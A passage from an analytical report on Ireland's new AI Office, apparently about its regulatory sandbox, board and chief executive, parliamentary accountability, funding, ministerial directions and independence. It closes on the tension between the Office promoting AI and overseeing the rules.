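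Instead of building a sandbox alone, Ireland can set one up with other member states or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. Section 46 allows the Minister's regulations to provide for this. Joining would save money, but an Irish start-up might then have to work with a foreign authority that knows little about the Irish regulators.

The European Commission's implementing act will determine much of how the sandbox works. A draft existed by 14 December 2025, and Lynch and Davis still called it a draft in June 2026. The Omnibus then required the act to also cover the governance of sandboxes, including supervision by data protection authorities. Under Article 58, the act must also ensure that participation in one member state's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. The Minister's regulations have to fit these rules, which is a good reason not to write them too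 early.

In May 2026 the sandbox was still a plan. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* reported that it would be one of the Office's tools for a "secondary objective" of promoting innovation, and that a skeleton staff was already in place. Section 46 came into operation on 31 July, leaving the Minister and the Office about a year to meet the new deadline.

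### Will companies apply?

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three challenges for national sandboxes: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. In Ireland, attracting providers may prove the hardest, partly because of the timetable. If the sandbox opens on the final permitted day, developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have four months before the high-risk rules apply to them on 2 December 2027, or one month if the Office takes the full three months to decide on their applications.

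Some developers would do better to skip the sandbox. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. A developer with an almost finished recruitment tool in the summer of 2027 would gain more from selling it to a first private employer by November than from joining the sandbox. The sandbox will be more useful to companies whose systems are still years from sale, and to those that need Article 59 to access data.

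The guidance is also more useful if the Office coordinates with other regulators. The Office would run the sandbox, but a sectoral regulator will usually supervise the product once it is on sale. That regulator must take the exit report into account but does not have to agree with the Office's interpretation of the AI Act. The Galway hospital would therefore want the Health Products Regulatory Authority to agree to the guidance before the start-up builds the triage tool around it.

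## Independence, governance, staff and money

The Office has to win over regulators and companies, which will be harder if they see it as an arm of the government. The Oireachtas made it a separate legal body, and section 9(5) provides that it "shall be independent in the performance of its functions". But that sentence begins "Subject to this Act", and other sections give the Minister considerable influence over the Office.

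### The board

Section 12 makes a board of seven responsible for the Office's "governance and oversight". The board must meet at least once every three months, with five members present, and it decides by majority.

The Minister appoints all seven board members. Normally the Minister must choose from people recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. The 2026 Act waived this requirement for the first board if the Minister designated the members before section 12 came into operation on 31 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment published the names on 5 August in *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*. The announcement does not mention a selection process, so the Minister probably used the waiver.

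| Member | Relevant experience |
|---|---|
| Mary Doyle (chair) | Former senior civil servant in the Taoiseach's (prime minister's), health and education departments |
| Deirdre Ahern | Law professor at Trinity College Dublin who studies AI regulation; former member of the government's AI Advisory Council |
| Michelle Kearney | Official in the Minister's department who led the work of setting up the Office |
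| Siobhan Noble | Chief data and AI officer of a financial services company |
| Donal Rooney | Chartered accountant and former finance chief; director of Enterprise Ireland, the state agency for Irish business |
| Alessandra Sala | Senior director of AI at a media company; chairs an international group on deepfakes |
| Alan Smeaton | Emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University; former member of the AI Advisory Council |

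The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* identified the two companies as Carne, which serves investment funds, and Shutterstock, an image library. The Office needs their executives' knowledge of how companies build and buy AI, but both firms may well fall under the rules it coordinates. Section 23 deals with this by requiring a member with a material interest in a matter to disclose that interest, leave the room and not vote.

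The board has plenty of expertise in law, computing and public administration. None of the published biographies lists work for a trade union or an equality body, although recruitment is one of the main high-risk uses of AI.

Section 14 limits three ordinary members of the first board to terms of at most three years, and the chair and the other three to at most four. The staggered terms mean that the whole board need not leave at once. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* wrongly reported that the members would serve for five years, perhaps because that is the maximum for later appointments.

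Board members can serve two consecutive terms, up to eight years in total. The Minister can reappoint them without a new selection process, which gives members who want a second term a reason to avoid quarrelling with the Minister. The Minister can remove a member for neglect, incapacity, misbehaviour or a serious conflict of interest, or if removal is necessary for the board to work effectively and efficiently. That last ground is broad enough to cover a serious disagreement about how to run the Office. The Minister must give reasons, allow 30 working days for a reply and consider the board's views, but does not have to inform parliament.

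### The chief executive

Paul Byrne, the first chief executive, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. He was its executive director of education, innovation and AI and had earlier run its regulatory operations, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. He also held a senior post at CORU, the regulator of health and social care professionals, and worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the 15 authorities he must now coordinate. He is president of CLEAR, an international alliance of professional regulators, and wrote its principles for regulators' use of AI.

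Much of this experience is in licensing people. The AI Act is closer to product safety law, so the Office will need product safety expertise from its staff or from regulators such as the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission.

Section 24 allowed the Minister to designate the first chief executive directly. The board will appoint later ones with the Minister's consent, for terms of up to five years and no more than ten years in total. The chief executive answers to the board and may speak at its meetings, but is not a board member.

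Only the board can dismiss the chief executive. It must first ask for the Minister's views, and the Minister must then lay the board's reasons before parliament. This is one of the stronger protections in the 2026 Act, because a Minister who wanted to dismiss a chief executive would have to persuade the board or replace enough of its members.

### Accountability to parliament and the public

The Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's auditor, examines the Office's accounts each year. The Dáil's Public Accounts Committee can question the chief executive about spending, efficiency and how the Office evaluates its own work. Other parliamentary committees can ask about the Office's general administration, but not about matters before a court or tribunal.

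When appearing before any of these committees, the chief executive must not question or give an opinion on the merits of government policy. Irish statutes often include this rule to keep officials out of party politics. It also means that if the Minister ordered the Office to follow a policy, Byrne could not tell a committee whether he thought the policy was wise.

The Office must send the Minister a strategy statement "as soon as practicable" after its establishment. The statement covers the three years after the year of submission. If the Office submits it in 2026, it will cover 2027 to 2029. If the Office submits it in January 2027, it will cover 2028 to 2030, leaving the Office without a statutory strategy for 2027, when the sandbox must open and the first high-risk rules begin to apply.

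The Office has until the end of June 2028 to submit its first annual report. Section 40 normally requires a report within six months of the end of each year, but if the first period is shorter than six months, it is combined with the following year. The Office existed for only five months of 2026, so its first report will cover August 2026 to December 2027. In the meantime, Parliament can use the audited accounts and committee hearings to oversee the Office.

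Freedom of information law covers only records about the "general administration" of the Office's functions. That probably includes recruitment, pay, contracts and internal procedures, but not the records that journalists and campaigners would most want, such as those showing how the Office assessed a complaint or what it advised the Minister. The exclusion goes well beyond companies' trade secrets and open investigations, which there is a reasonable case for protecting.

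Staff, board members and consultants commit an offence if they disclose confidential information without authority. This covers commercially sensitive material and anything else the Office declares confidential. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €250,000 fine. Whistleblowers who make a protected disclosure are exempt.

### Staff and money

Under section 34, the Office needs the Minister's approval and the consent of the minister responsible for public expenditure to set staff numbers, grades and pay. It can take staff on secondment from other public bodies if both the Minister and the employee consent.

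Consultants are easier to hire than permanent staff because section 35 lets the Office engage those it considers necessary without asking either minister, as long as it has regard to the public expenditure minister's guidelines on fees. If ministers refused a permanent post for a machine-learning specialist, the Office could hire one on contract. This would be a quick way to help a small regulator with a difficult case, but the knowledge might leave with the consultant.

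The Minister's department funds the Office. Under section 37, the Minister "may" advance funds each year, with the consent of the public expenditure minister, but need not provide a minimum amount. Unlike the Central Bank and the communications regulator, the Office has no industry levy. It also does not keep the fines. Rose Conway-Walsh's call in the Dáil for independent resourcing therefore addressed a real weakness.

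The government allocated €1.4 million for 2026 to establish the Office, according to eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Budget 2026* (2025) lists the Office first among the priorities for a €25.5 million increase in day-to-day funding, which brought the department's total to €618 million. The same announcement included €4.7 million for the department's part in Ireland's EU presidency, more than three times the Office's allocation.

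If each employee cost €100,000 a year including overheads, €1.4 million would pay for 14 people for a year, with nothing left for consultants, software or public campaigns. That amount was probably enough for a body that opened at the end of July and had only a skeleton staff in May. It would be very little for 2027, when the Office has to prepare a sandbox, build the AI register, handle complaints and find experts for 15 authorities.

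The budget for 2027, announced on 6 October 2026, includes money for the Office to promote AI literacy and adoption. Kitson (2026), in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*, reports this funding without giving an amount. The budget also provides €150 million from the National Training Fund for AI skills.

### What the Minister can direct

Section 11 lets the Minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and the Office must obey. Some of its functions are exempt from these directions.

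| Function | Can the Minister give a direction? |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the competent authorities | No |
| Helping them cooperate, share information and investigate jointly | No |
| Giving them access to expertise | No |
| Nominating and assigning adjudicators | No |
| Promoting AI innovation and literacy | Yes |
| Raising public awareness of AI and of rights and duties | Yes |
| Advising the Minister | Yes |
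| Any function the Minister adds by order | Yes |
| Acting as single point of contact | Yes |
| Keeping the AI register | Yes |
| Making agreements with foreign bodies | Yes |
| Running the cooperation forum | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Setting up and running sandboxes | Yes |
| Assessing and forwarding complaints | Yes |

The exemptions protect the Office's main task and keep the Minister out of decisions on fines. It is unclear whether they also cover the forum, but a court might well find that they do, because the forum's purpose is coordination and information exchange.

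Complaints are a more worrying gap. If the government adopted a policy of sending complaints about very large platforms to Brussels whenever the law permits, the Minister could direct the Office to follow it. The Office might then send a complaint about TikTok's recommender systems to Brussels without any Irish regulator having looked at it. The Minister could not simply order the Office to drop the complaint, because a direction has to rest on a government policy and cannot override the AI Act.

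The Minister must lay a copy of each direction before both houses of parliament, but section 11 sets no deadline for doing so. Publicity restrains the Minister, since an embarrassing direction would be hard to hide. Neither house can annul a direction, although either can annul the Minister's sandbox regulations or an order that gives the Office new functions.

Government policy on AI may soon become more detailed. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported that Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach, planned to chair a new cabinet committee on the regulation and impact of AI. Any policy the government adopts on the committee's advice could be the basis for a direction.

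### How independent is the Office?

The Office is quite well protected from interference in individual cases, partly because it decides few of them. The regulators investigate, and the adjudicators decide most fines. Section 118 declares the adjudicators independent without the qualification "Subject to this Act".

Section 9(2) limits the Office's freedom to set its own priorities. It requires the Office to have regard to the policies and objectives of the government and of any minister, where they affect its functions. "Have regard" means that the Office must consider a policy but may depart from it for good reason. This duty is weaker than a direction, but it has no exemption for coordination, so the Office must consider ministerial policy even in coordination work, where the Minister cannot give it directions.

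Control over staff and money probably matters more than either power. A Minister who disliked the Office's work could slow it down by refusing a few posts. Few people outside the Office would notice this, whereas parliament could see a direction.

The Minister is also one of the 15 authorities. If the Minister's officials and the Workplace Relations Commission interpreted the AI Act differently, the Office would have to mediate between the Commission and the Minister, who controls the Office's budget. The ban on directions about coordination is especially valuable in such a dispute, but the Office would still be under pressure to side with the Minister.

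Michelle Kearney's place on the board adds to this concern because she works for a Minister whose wishes the board may have to resist. She has only one vote in seven, though, and she knows the Office's structures well because she led the work of setting them up. Section 23 would probably not require her to leave when the board discusses a direction or the budget, because its definition of a material interest, taken from a 1995 ethics law, mainly concerns personal benefit. The board could ask her to stand aside from such discussions, or the Minister could avoid appointing serving officials in future.

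The AI Act sets a fairly modest standard of independence. Article 70(1) requires competent authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not require them to be separate from government, and Ireland has designated two ministers. Data protection law is much stricter, because it forbids supervisory authorities to take instructions from anybody. Article 70(1) would apply directly to the Office once a statutory instrument designates it as a market surveillance authority. The Office could then cite the article against a direction that would make it treat complaints unfairly.

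The Office can therefore fairly be called independent in its legal status and its work with regulators, but not fully independent in its budget, staffing and promotion of AI. Parliament could make it more independent with small changes in the further AI legislation that the government has promised. It could exempt complaints and the AI register from directions, and require the Minister to publish any refusal of the Office's requests for staff.

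### Promoting AI while overseeing the rules

The Office has to promote AI innovation and help regulators enforce the law on AI. The objection to combining these jobs is that a body judged by how widely people use a technology will be reluctant to draw attention to the technology's harms. For example, the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that promotion had weakened its safety work.

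The government's own descriptions of the Office give the objection some force. Section 9 refers to promoting "AI innovation and literacy" and does not mention adoption, but the department lists driving "AI innovation and adoption" among the Office's tasks. Its statement on the 2026 budget also put adoption before "proportionate regulation". Government of Ireland's *Grow*, a chapter of the national digital strategy of February 2026, includes the Office among measures to make Ireland more attractive to global technology businesses, some of which Irish regulators may have to investigate.

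Business groups welcome the promotional role. Kitson reports that Victor Timon, who chairs Digital Business Ireland, said the Office could help create conditions for more businesses to invest and adopt new technologies.

The best answer to the objection is that the Office does not make the main enforcement decisions. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could approve an unsafe reactor, the Office cannot approve an unsafe AI system or stop a regulator from investigating one. The two aims also overlap. The AI Act seeks to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that understands the rules is less likely to break them, and literacy can include teaching people when not to rely on AI.

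This answer works well for coordination but less well where the Office uses its own judgement. The Office assesses complaints and decides how to present the AI register. It would also choose sandbox participants and give them guidance that can protect them from fines. An Office eager to attract investment might be too generous in the sandbox or too slow to forward an awkward complaint. The conflict would grow if the Office became a market surveillance authority and had to inspect products itself.

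The Minister's powers also favour promoting AI. The Minister can direct the Office to promote AI and provide money specifically for that, but cannot direct it to coordinate regulators more actively. An awareness campaign could easily take some of the Office's small staff away from complaints or from helping regulators.

Splitting such a small body in two would be wasteful. Under existing law, the Office could instead put complaints and promotion under different managers, and publish how many complaints it receives, where it sends them and how long each step takes.
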